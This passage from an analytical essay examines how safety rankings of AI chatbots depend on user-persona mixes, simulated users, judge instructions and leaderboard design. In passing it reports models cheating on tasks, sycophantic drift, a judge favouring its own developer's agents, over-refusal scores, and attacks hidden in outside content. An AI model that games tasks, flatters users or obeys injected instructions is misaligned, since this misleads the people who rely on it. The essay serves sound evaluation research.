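| Guarded | 10% | 8% |
| Simulated, half of each kind | 6% | 10% |
| Real, 90 percent guarded | 9.2% | 8.4% |

If 90 percent of real distressed users are guarded, C is safer with distressed users and A no longer dominates it. In that case, the test understates A's harm rate by 3.2 points and overstates C's by 1.6. No distortion shared by both models could produce these errors, because it would have to make the lower of two real rates come out higher in the test.

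C is safer with this persona whenever more than 83 percent of real distressed users are guarded. The effect on the overall ranking is smaller. A still leads by 1.92 points under the 95/4/1 mix. In a population of only general and distressed users, C would lead only if at least 71 percent were distressed. Splitting the persona in two would reveal the crossing, but testers would first have to suspect that both kinds of user exist.

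### How simulated users differ from real ones

The best evidence on these errors comes mostly from tests of AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks for a user. In these tests, success is easier to check than harm. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench, which tests how an agent handles requests from an online shop's customers. The agent succeeds if it makes exactly the right changes to the shop's database and gives the customer all the information they need.

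They kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 percent with Sonnet 4.5, a difference of almost 9 points that doesn't reflect any change in the agent. They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty and averaged the gap between the agent's success rate with people and its success rate with simulated users.

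That gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent completed 50 percent of tasks for simulated users, 50.6 percent for Standard American English speakers and 39.4 percent for AAVE speakers. So the simulation got the average success rate about right for Standard American English speakers but overestimated it for AAVE speakers.

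Misstated harm rates would affect a ranking about as much as a modest error in the user mix. If the harm is a failed task and the test misstates the failure rate by the same factor for every agent, a population split evenly between the two dialects would need weights of about 45 and 55 percent to correct for the error, with the larger weight on AAVE speakers. Many evaluators don't know their user mix that precisely. But Seshadri and colleagues tested only one agent, so their results don't show whether the factor is the same for others.

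The pattern across tasks also doesn't look like a simple scale error. On tasks where the agent always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8 percent of US participants. On tasks where it succeeded 60 percent of the time in simulation, it succeeded only 39.0 percent of the time with people. Some of this is expected, because Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by just five simulated runs, and the agent will tend to do better the next time on tasks where it was unlucky.

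*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) suggests why the results differ. It compares 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 τ-bench tasks, again with a fixed agent. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the real ones. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. An agent that handles vague or annoyed customers badly could therefore look as good in simulation as one that handles them well, so the simulation error would differ between models.

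In *RealUserSim* (2026), Zhu, Tan and colleagues measured how closely a simulated user resembles a particular real one. They took 600 real conversations with chatbots, had GPT-4o replay the user's side, and asked an AI judge whether the two versions matched on five aspects of behaviour. The simulator matched the real user in 24.2 percent of comparisons when it was given only the user's goal. A profile built from the user's real messages raised this to 45.3 percent. Technical knowledge raised both averages, because it matched 93 percent of the time with or without a profile. On the other four aspects, such as writing style and mood, the profile raised the match rate from 6.9 to 33.3 percent.

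Safety personas usually rely on instructions about mood and manner, the kind Zhu and colleagues found least reliable. When told to be "extremely distraught", Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions about sobbing, while GPT-4o just said it was upset. In τ-bench's retail tasks, removing such instructions cut the agent's failure rate from 39.5 to 22.8 percent when GPT-4o played the customer, but only from 50.9 to 49.1 percent when GPT-5-mini did. The instructions therefore multiplied failures by about 1.7 with one simulator and 1.04 with the other, so a persona's scale error $a_k$ depends on which model plays it. Changing the simulator can have the same effect as changing the user mix. Zhu and colleagues used only GPT-4.1 as the agent, so they didn't test whether changing the simulator changes the order of agents.

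Giving a simulated user more background doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, built profiles from how people had played economic games and used them to simulate new players under new rules. Profiles with a single well-chosen trait predicted the results better than no profile, and adding more traits didn't clearly help. But profiles taken from a different type of game sometimes predicted worse than no profile. A persona based on survey answers may have the same problem when it is used to simulate someone in a crisis.

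### Do people rank the models in the same order?

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) directly compared simulated users with real ones, although it measured preference, not harm. In the

experiment, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models without knowing which was which. One model was fine-tuned on the participant's own earlier ratings, one was fine-tuned on everyone's pooled ratings, one was the unmodified model, and one was given a description of the participant in its prompt. GPT-4o then simulated each participant in a copy of the experiment.

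People preferred the models in the order just given. When GPT-4o held its own conversations and then ranked the models, it produced the same order, and the estimated strengths of the four models had a correlation of 0.98 with those from people. When it only read the human conversations and ranked the models, the correlation was 0.99 but the top two swapped places, so even a correlation that high doesn't guarantee the right winner. The swap doesn't count much against GPT-4o, since people barely separated those two models themselves. Their average ratings differed by 1.46 points out of 100, and the difference in how often people ranked each one first wasn't significant.

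The agreement is much weaker for individuals. Kirk and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare each person's ranking with that of their simulated double. Tau averaged 0.11 when the double held its own conversations and 0.22 when the double read the person's conversations. By comparison, people's own ratings and rankings agreed at 0.57. The simulation still got the overall order right, presumably because many of the individual errors cancelled out.

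Kirk and colleagues deliberately cancelled one bias by shuffling the order of the models in each trial. GPT-4o ranked the model listed first as the best in 44.9 percent of its own trials and the model listed last in only 7.2 percent. With shuffling, this bias helped all four models about equally, but it would have decided the ranking if the order had been fixed.

Some of the other differences are more worrying for safety tests. The simulated users resembled one another far more than real people did, most of all in conversations about emotional wellbeing, which makes hidden subgroups like the guarded users easy to miss. With real people, flattery by the user led to more flattery by the model in its next reply, and vice versa, but with simulated users, the model became less flattering when the user became more so. If a chatbot does harm by gradually joining in with a user's delusion, a simulated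 user may not trigger this, and the test would make the models most prone to it look safer than they are.

*EIBench* (2026), a test of how well models handle a user's emotions, suggests that simulators agree with each other more than with people. Rankings from two simulators from different companies had a rank correlation of 0.93 with each other, but 0.82 and 0.70 with a ranking based on human choices. Most of the disagreement involved a few models. Gemini, for example, often used phrases like "let's figure this out together", and simulators may give such cues less weight than people do. Switching from one simulator to the other would not have revealed this model-specific error.

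This weakens the evidence from tests that only swap simulators. In *TurnFlow* (2026), four models kept the same order with three different simulators on 100 scenarios, and no model's pass rate moved by more than 4 points. But the gap between the OpenAI and Anthropic models grew from 5 points to 10, more than either pass rate moved, which suggests that simulator error doesn't affect all models equally and so doesn't fully cancel out when they are compared. With 100 scenarios, much of this change could be noise. In a similar check in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026), one agent's score ranged from 53.8 to 65.6 percent depending on the models used as simulator and judge, while GPT-5 models stayed ahead of Gemini 2.5 models throughout.

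### Changing the judge's instructions

The judge can distort the rates even if the conversations are realistic. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' answers to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them under 12 sets of instructions. All 12 used the same definition of harm, but some told the judge to assess each answer claim by claim and others asked for one overall verdict. Some also told the judge that it was a safety expert. Three of the 12 sets gave these harm rates.

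| Judge's instructions | DeepSeek V3 | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-4.1 | MiniMax M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, expert, first wording | 15.3% | 7.9% | 5.8% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| Overall verdict, expert, first wording | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 11.6% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Overall verdict, neutral, third wording | 37.5% | 23.0% | 21.8% | 17.5% | 5.2% | 0.5% |

DeepSeek V3's rate varied by as much as 24.2 points across the 12 sets of instructions. Most of the variation came from rewording instructions that asked for the same thing in the same way. The order of the models changed much less, with a mean Kendall's tau of 0.89 between sets. Ignoring ties, this means that about one of the 15 pairs of models switched order between any two sets, on average.

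The reversals were mainly in the middle of the ranking. Zhang resampled the requests and counted how often a pair of models switched order between at least two sets of instructions. GLM-5 and Sonnet switched in 83.6 percent of the resamples, and Kimi and Sonnet in 67.9 percent. DeepSeek was the least safe model under all 12 sets. MiniMax and GPT-4.1 switched in 51.5 percent of the resamples, so only DeepSeek's last place was secure, although Zhang also describes MiniMax's first place as stable. Sonnet also judged its own answers, which makes its position harder to trust.

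The error may be the same for every model, even though GPT-4.1 and Kimi tie at 3.9 percent in the first row and are 12.3 points apart in the last. A shared error would give equally harmful models equal rates within a category of request, but each of these figures is an average over seven categories. The harm rate for copyright requests, which are a quarter of the total, changed by up to 39.6 points, while no other category's rate changed by more than 5.4. Copyright could therefore account for most of the change in the six models' average rate, which ranged from 5.7 to 17.6 percent. The judge may have become stricter about copyright for every model, which works like giving copyright requests more weight. If Kimi reproduces more copyrighted text than GPT-4.1, that would widen the gap between them. Each model's rate in each category would show whether this explanation is right.

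### Are rankings sturdier than rates?

Rankings probably survive such errors better than rates do. Any part of the error that all models share within a persona either cancels out of the comparison or acts like a change of mix, and the rest matters only if it exceeds the gap between two models. These results support this for models that are far apart, though often because the gap is large rather than because the errors cancel. In Zhang's data, the gap between DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 ranged from 10 to 32 points. It varied almost as much as DeepSeek's rate did, but never came near zero. For GLM-5 and Sonnet, much of the error did cancel, since each model's rate moved by 17 to 19 points and the gap between them by only 9. They still changed places because the gap was small to begin with.

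Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, measured how much the gap between two agents' success rates matters. They ran 25 agents, made from 14 models at different settings, on customer-service tasks with simulated users. They compared an AI judge's ranking of the agents with a ranking by actual success, determined mostly by checking the database. The rank correlation was 0.94, and 0.93 when a different model played the user. But when two agents' success rates were less than 10 points apart, the judge preferred the worse agent 31 percent of the time, compared with under 1 percent for all other pairs.

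Such close pairs made up 30 percent of all pairs and 55 percent of those among the better half of the agents. At these error rates, the judge would get about one pair in ten wrong overall, and about one in six among the better agents. The leading products in a persona test are likely to have close scores too. The judge Claude Opus 4.8 also favoured Claude agents by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, relative to GPT-5.5's scores. That bias hardly affected a ranking of 25 agents with widely spread scores, but it could easily change which of two good agents ranks higher.

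The 0.94 correlation is optimistic for a whole evaluation because Bodhwani and colleagues calculated both rankings from the same simulated conversations. It tests the judge but can't reveal an error in the simulated users that affects both rankings.

Checking whether simulated users seem realistic can miss errors that differ between models. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, told a simulated user to favour one agent by excusing its mistakes and accepting flawed work. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but three existing methods for checking simulators failed to detect the bias. A new check, which compares the ranking with one based on real users' reactions, identified the biased tests almost perfectly when every sampled conversation was biased, but did little better than chance when only a tenth were.

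Zhou and colleagues also compared six simulators and found that the one whose ranking agreed best with real users wasn't the one that behaved most like them. Even a lifelike simulator can rank models wrongly if it tests one of them less harshly than the others, and a simulator that treats them all alike can rank them correctly without being realistic.

If the remaining errors are scale errors, an evaluator could in principle measure each $a_k$ on a small sample of real users and correct the weights. Bodhwani and colleagues tried something close to this, using human ratings to reweight six types of simulated user. The correlation with actual success rose from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data they used to choose the weights, but fell to 0.68 when they left out one type of user at a time.

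A more cautious option is to set limits on the scale errors, as with the shares of users, and check whether the ranking holds at the extremes. Under the invented limits for a general chatbot, A beat B by at least 0.58 points at every corner of the plausible set. The lead was smallest at the corner where 2 percent of users are deluded. It disappears there if the test overstates harm with general users by a factor of about 2.5 and measures harm with the other groups correctly. Simulated users who push much harder than ordinary people could plausibly produce an error of that size.

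## What should be reported, and which model chosen, when the order depends on the mix?

Even when two models swap places as the mix changes, an evaluator has to report results and a buyer has to choose a model. The checks in the earlier sections work best in a fixed order, because an early result can make a later check unnecessary. For example, if one model dominates another, there is no reversal point to look for.

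### The checks in order

1. Publish the harm rate for every model and persona, with the number of conversations behind it. "8 of 20" and "400 of 1,000" are both 40 percent, but the first is compatible with a much wider range of true rates. Name the simulator and the judge, and give their instructions and the threshold for harm.
2. Compare each pair of models persona by persona, and mark whether one dominates or the two cross.
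3. For each pair that crosses, give the reversal point and its distance from the assumed mix.
4. Say which user mixes are plausible for the product and why, and check the order at the corners of that set.
5. Add the sampling error, both for the crossings and for the leader's smallest lead in the plausible set.
6. Remove one persona at a time and see whether any crossing disappears.
7. State which positions hold under every mix, which hold only under the plausible ones, and which remain open.

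The evaluator should decide which mixes are plausible before seeing any results. A one-point change in a limit can make a robust ranking fragile, as with the companion app, so anyone who sets the limits afterwards can choose whether the ranking is called robust.

For the invented models, the evaluator could report that C is the least safe under every mix, that A is safer than B if fewer than 4.76 percent of users are deluded, and that B is safer than A if more than 9.09 percent are. A therefore ranks first for the general chatbot, while the order of A and B is undetermined for the companion app. With 1,000 conversations per model and persona, the evaluator would have to add that sampling error could still reverse A's lead under the mix least favourable to A.

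Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, give a good example of the last step. They tested whether eight models report expert opinion when asked for it and take their own position when asked for one, and they combined four measures into one score. They say which of their conclusions survive a change in the weights, and ask readers to trust those conclusions more than the overall score. They also warn that they scaled one measure against the models in the test, so adding an unusual model would change every model's score. Some alternatives to an average harm rate have this problem too, though the average itself does not.

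### Removing one persona at a time

The sixth check tests whether an order depends on a single type of user. The table gives the result for the invented example, with the remaining personas given equal shares.

| Persona removed | A and B | A's aggregate | B's aggregate | C's aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cross | 15.7% | 10.0% | 19.3% |
| General | Cross | 23.0% | 14.0% | 27.5% |
| Distressed | Cross | 20.5% | 11.0% | 24.0% |
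| Deluded | A dominates | 3.5% | 5.0% | 6.5% |

Without the deluded users, A ranks ahead of B under any mix of the other two groups, so B's first place depends entirely on the deluded-user column of the table. C stays last under every mix, because removing a persona can't create a crossing.

Deluded users still belong in the test, since they may be the reason for running it, but the evaluator should check their results for errors. If the simulated deluded user is unrealistic, or the judge is too lenient towards B's replies to that user, correcting the mistake could make A the safer model for every type of user.

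The check can miss a dependence when personas overlap. Suppose the testers had split the deluded user into two personas, and B was much safer with both. Removing either one would leave the crossing in place, so the order would seem not to depend on any single persona. Evaluators should also remove whole groups of similar personas.

Recalculating the aggregates can mislead in the other direction. If the evaluator removes general users from the 95/4/1 mix and scales up the rest, the new mix is 80 percent distressed users and 20 percent deluded users, and B leads by 2.4 points. But this reversal comes from discarding 95 percent of the population, so it is weak evidence about whether A's lead is fragile. Checking which crossings disappear is safer.

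### Rules for choosing one model

If the full report does not settle the order of A and B, the choice depends on the buyer's decision rule.

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected harm rate at 95/4/1 | 1.59% | 2.42% | 3.70% | A |
| Lowest rate with the worst persona | 40% | 20% | 45% | B |
| Smallest maximum regret over all mixes | 20 points | 2 points | 25 points | B |

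The expected rate counts every harmful conversation equally, whoever the user is. In 100,000 conversations at the 95/4/1 mix, choosing A over B prevents 1,030 harmful conversations with general and distressed users and causes 200 more with deluded users. Someone who picks B at this mix must think that harm to a deluded user is more than about five times as bad (1,030/200) as harm to another user, or refuse to accept more harm to one group in exchange for less harm to others.

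The worst-persona rule does reject it. The rule protects whichever group fares worst, regardless of its size, so it would pick B even if only one user in a million were deluded, and better usage data could never change that. One new persona with a very high harm rate can also determine the choice by itself, and a simulated user who is too tough can change it.

Regret is the difference between a model's aggregate harm rate and that of the best available model under the same mix. If everyone is deluded, A does 20 points worse than B. B's regret is at most 2 points, when everyone is distressed. Checking the single-persona mixes is enough to find a model's maximum regret, because no blend of personas produces a higher one. Choosing the model with the lowest maximum regret suits a buyer who knows nothing about the mix and wants to limit avoidable harm. But this rule gives an all-deluded population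 as much weight as any other, which is hard to justify for a product with millions of users.

A buyer can apply the same rules to the plausible mixes only. For the general chatbot, A is ahead at every corner, so it has no regret. For the companion app, A's largest regret is 1.00 point and B's is 1.19, which favours A. But A's highest aggregate harm rate in the set is 6.9 percent and B's is 6.2, which favours B. Both comparisons use the same evidence about users, so the buyer has to decide whether to limit the harm itself or the harm that a different choice would have avoided.

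When buyers choose the model with the smallest maximum regret, adding a model can change the order of the existing ones. If an invented model G, with harm rates of 3, 8 and 5 percent, is added to the companion-app comparison, A's largest regret rises to 1.70 points because G does so well when many users are deluded. B's stays at 1.19, and G's is 1.63. Buyers would now choose B instead of A, although the harm rates of A and B haven't changed and G isn't chosen. With expected rates or worst-persona rates, a new model can rank first, but it can't change the order of the others.

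### Using more than one model

A company that can run two models doesn't have to choose. Sending deluded users to B and everyone else to A gives

$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.04 \times 6 + 0.01 \times 20 = 1.39 \text{ percent}$$

That is below A's 1.59 percent and B's 2.42. Routing helps here only because A and B cross.

Routing also requires the company to recognise deluded users. Sending a deluded user to B lowers that user's risk by 20 percentage points, while sending a general user there by mistake raises that user's risk from 1 to 2 percent. If the company recognises 80 percent of deluded users, routing beats using A alone as long as fewer than about 16 percent of other users are sent to B, which should be achievable. If only 0.07 percent of users are deluded, as in OpenAI's estimate for possible psychosis or mania, the limit drops to about 1 percent, which is much harder to meet.

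The calculation assumes the company recognises what kind of user it has before any harm is done. But a delusion may become apparent only after several turns, and the harm rates in the table don't cover a switch mid-conversation, because they come from whole conversations with one model. Routing also involves a value judgement, because the company has to infer people's mental state and give them a different product based on it, perhaps without telling them.

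### The dispute over single-number leaderboards

Most published rankings offer neither a choice of rules nor a router. They give one order, and people disagree about whether they should.

One argument for reporting a single order is that buyers need one. A school that wants to license a chatbot has to pick a model, and few schools have anyone who could estimate a user mix. Letting everyone choose their own weights also invites cherry-picking, because the sellers of A and B can each publish a mix that puts their model first. Dominance prevents the seller of C from doing this. A convention for the weights, set in advance by someone else, would prevent all the sellers from doing it.

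Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) introduced a common set of five safety benchmarks in *HELM Safety*. They complained that developers mostly reported narrow and idiosyncratic selections of tests, and cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used on state-of-the-art models by March 2024. They proposed standardised public reporting as the remedy. This is a reason to use common tests, but a common table of results would serve this purpose as well as a common score.

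The Artificial Analysis Safety Index does give a common score. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026), the index draws on five evaluations and is meant to help users and decision-makers choose suitable models. It combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers. This "refusal-weighted mean" gives refusals more weight than answers because the harms it covers are so serious.

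Knowing that refusals have more weight doesn't settle the order. One of the five evaluations is a version of FORTRESS, a test of safeguards against threats to national security and public safety. The original *FORTRESS* (2025) reports risk and over-refusal separately, both out of 100, with lower scores better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.09 for risk and 21.8 for over-refusal, and OpenAI's o1 scored 21.69 and 5.2. o1 has the better weighted average unless risk gets more than about 69 percent of the weight. Weights of 60 and 75 percent on risk both favour refusals, but o1 leads at 60 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads at 75 percent.

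Such a weight combines an assumed mix with a severity, as in the persona case. If one request in a thousand is harmful, giving the two parts equal weight means treating a harmful answer as 999 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal. That ratio may be reasonable when the harmful answer is help with a chemical weapon.

Artificial Analysis avoids part of the problem by limiting its index to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. For now, it leaves out areas where the right response is a matter of judgement or depends heavily on context. A request with no legitimate use should be refused whoever sends it, so the type of user matters less. But models can still differ in which harmful requests they refuse, so their order can depend on how common each kind of request is. Readers also can't infer from the index's order how well the same models respond to a lonely or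 deluded user, because the right reply then depends on the person.

Equal weights can hide just as much about how models differ. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* presents an index that grades each model by the simple average of its scores on three dimensions. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (55, 93 and 65), DeepSeek V4 Flash (48, 96 and 68) and Grok 4.20 (53, 96 and 63) all get 71 out of 100. In every pair, each model beats the other on at least one dimension, so the tie depends on the weights.

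The opposite approach is to publish the results separately. The AI security company Gray Swan (2026) does this in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which has 17 benchmarks and results that others may examine and reuse. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least on its tasks (0.8 percent) and Gemini 4 Argon was best at resisting instructions hidden in outside content (compromised 2.3 percent of the time). A buyer whose agents read strangers' emails can give the second result more weight.

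### When users want different models

The critics' main objection is that an average may not describe any actual user. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, a to f. Sixty percent of users rank them from a down to f, and the other 40 percent rank them in reverse. Leaderboards built from users' votes usually fit a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model one quality score and predicts each vote from the difference between the two models' scores. In this example it ranks a first and f last, and a user in the minority who tries the top three gets the three models they like least.

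Haghtalab and colleagues also construct a second population in which the votes between any two models split in the same proportions as in the first, but everyone's favourite is among the top three. Both populations produce the same leaderboard, because it uses only the totals for each pair. Publishing an overall harm rate without the persona table loses information in the same way.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a condition called local stability, which a list of the top k models meets if no model outside the list is preferred to every model on it by more than 1/k of users. In the example, the list of a, b and c fails because 40 percent of users prefer f to all three, and the limit is a third. The standard ranking can also fail the condition on data from LMArena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. Haghtalab and colleagues' own method guarantees the condition only up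 to a constant factor, but it did better than that in their experiments.

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the single ranking with a small portfolio, a set of models or rankings chosen so that nearly every user has at least one that suits them. A simple way to build one is to keep adding the model that suits the most users still left out. In about 89,000 votes on 52 models from the same site, five rankings covered over 96 percent of the votes, meaning that at least one of the five predicted each of those votes to within a set margin. The single global ranking covered 21 percent. A portfolio of six models covered twice as many votes as the global top six.

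Much of the disagreement corresponded to differences in language. Grok 4 was among the top five overall but came last in votes from the Afro-Asiatic language family. Five rankings can fit the votes more closely than one, so some of the improvement in fit would appear even if users mostly agreed.

In the invented example, the portfolio is A and B, because either A or B is the safest model for each persona. A portfolio doesn't determine which of its models a particular person should use, so the routing problem remains.

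Both papers study what people prefer, and model rankings may depend less on the user when they measure harm. In SIM-VAIL, roughly three quarters of the differences between chatbots were the same whoever the user was. The 60/40 example is therefore probably more extreme than most safety comparisons, but when two models are close, a persona that makes up far less than 40 percent of users can determine which ranks higher.

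### Letting users set the weights

Buyers could also choose the mix themselves. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted 135,634 LMArena votes by the topic of the prompt and built an interface where people can select and weight topics and see how the ranking changes. Model rankings varied by topic. About 30 percent of the prompts concerned software or AI, so the site's overall ranking leans towards what developers want. Over a thousand prompts were just greetings, and people still picked a winner in 79 percent of those, which adds noise.

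Ten people tried the interface, and Jung and colleagues conclude that it made the rankings more transparent and helped people evaluate models for their own situation. The study didn't measure whether anyone chose a better model. Safety is harder, because a buyer may know how much coding their staff do but is unlikely to know how many of their customers are deluded. An interface for persona tests would need to show plausible limits and the points where the ranking reverses, because people given only a slider would be likely to guess.

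### Which leaderboards are easiest to rig?

Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, asked how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train on to put its model first. On a suite of 24 reasoning tasks with 4,507 models, the median was 13 tasks if the leaderboard ranks by the arithmetic mean, and 12 if it ranks by the median score or by majority votes between pairs of models. It was 22 for the mean win rate, which is the share of rivals a model beats on a task, averaged over all tasks. On a suite of 57 subjects with 22 models, the figures were 16 for the arithmetic mean and 44.5 for the mean win rate. They also proved that finding the smallest set of tasks to train on is NP-hard under the mean win rate, so no known method is fast in every case.

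The mean win rate, however, ignores the size of the gaps between models. In the invented example with equal shares, A beats both rivals with general and distressed users and one rival with deluded users, for a mean win rate of 83 percent. B's is 67 percent. This puts A first, although its average harm rate is 5.67 points higher than B's. B overtakes A on mean win rate only when more than half of users are deluded, whereas on average harm rate it does so at a share somewhere between 5 and 9 percent. Better protection against rigging doesn't seem a good enough reason to use a safety ranking that counts a 20-point gap the same as a 1-point gap.

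Publishing more detail can also make a leaderboard easier to overfit. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, simulated a developer who makes thousands of submissions to a leaderboard and learns from the feedback. The leaderboard revealed either only new record averages or the task-by-task scores of any submission that no earlier one dominated. Averaged over four benchmarks, the developer came first on the test but not on fresh data in 48.5 percent of trials with record averages and 95.2 percent with task-by-task scores. More submissions receive useful feedback in the second case because there are more ways to be best when several weightings of the tasks count.

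This is the best evidence for reporting a single number, but it applies less to persona tests. The attack used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others, whereas an evaluator who tests each released model once gives a developer far less to learn from. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes this problem. Reporting a single number also gave only limited protection, since the attack still produced a false winner about half the time.

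An evaluator can therefore mostly satisfy both sides. To prevent cherry-picking, the evaluator can announce one mix before testing and use it for the headline order. The evaluator can also publish the persona table beside that order for buyers whose users differ from the mix, and guard against the kind of gaming that Allouah and Duchi describe by keeping some scenarios private and rerunning the leading models on them before naming a winner.
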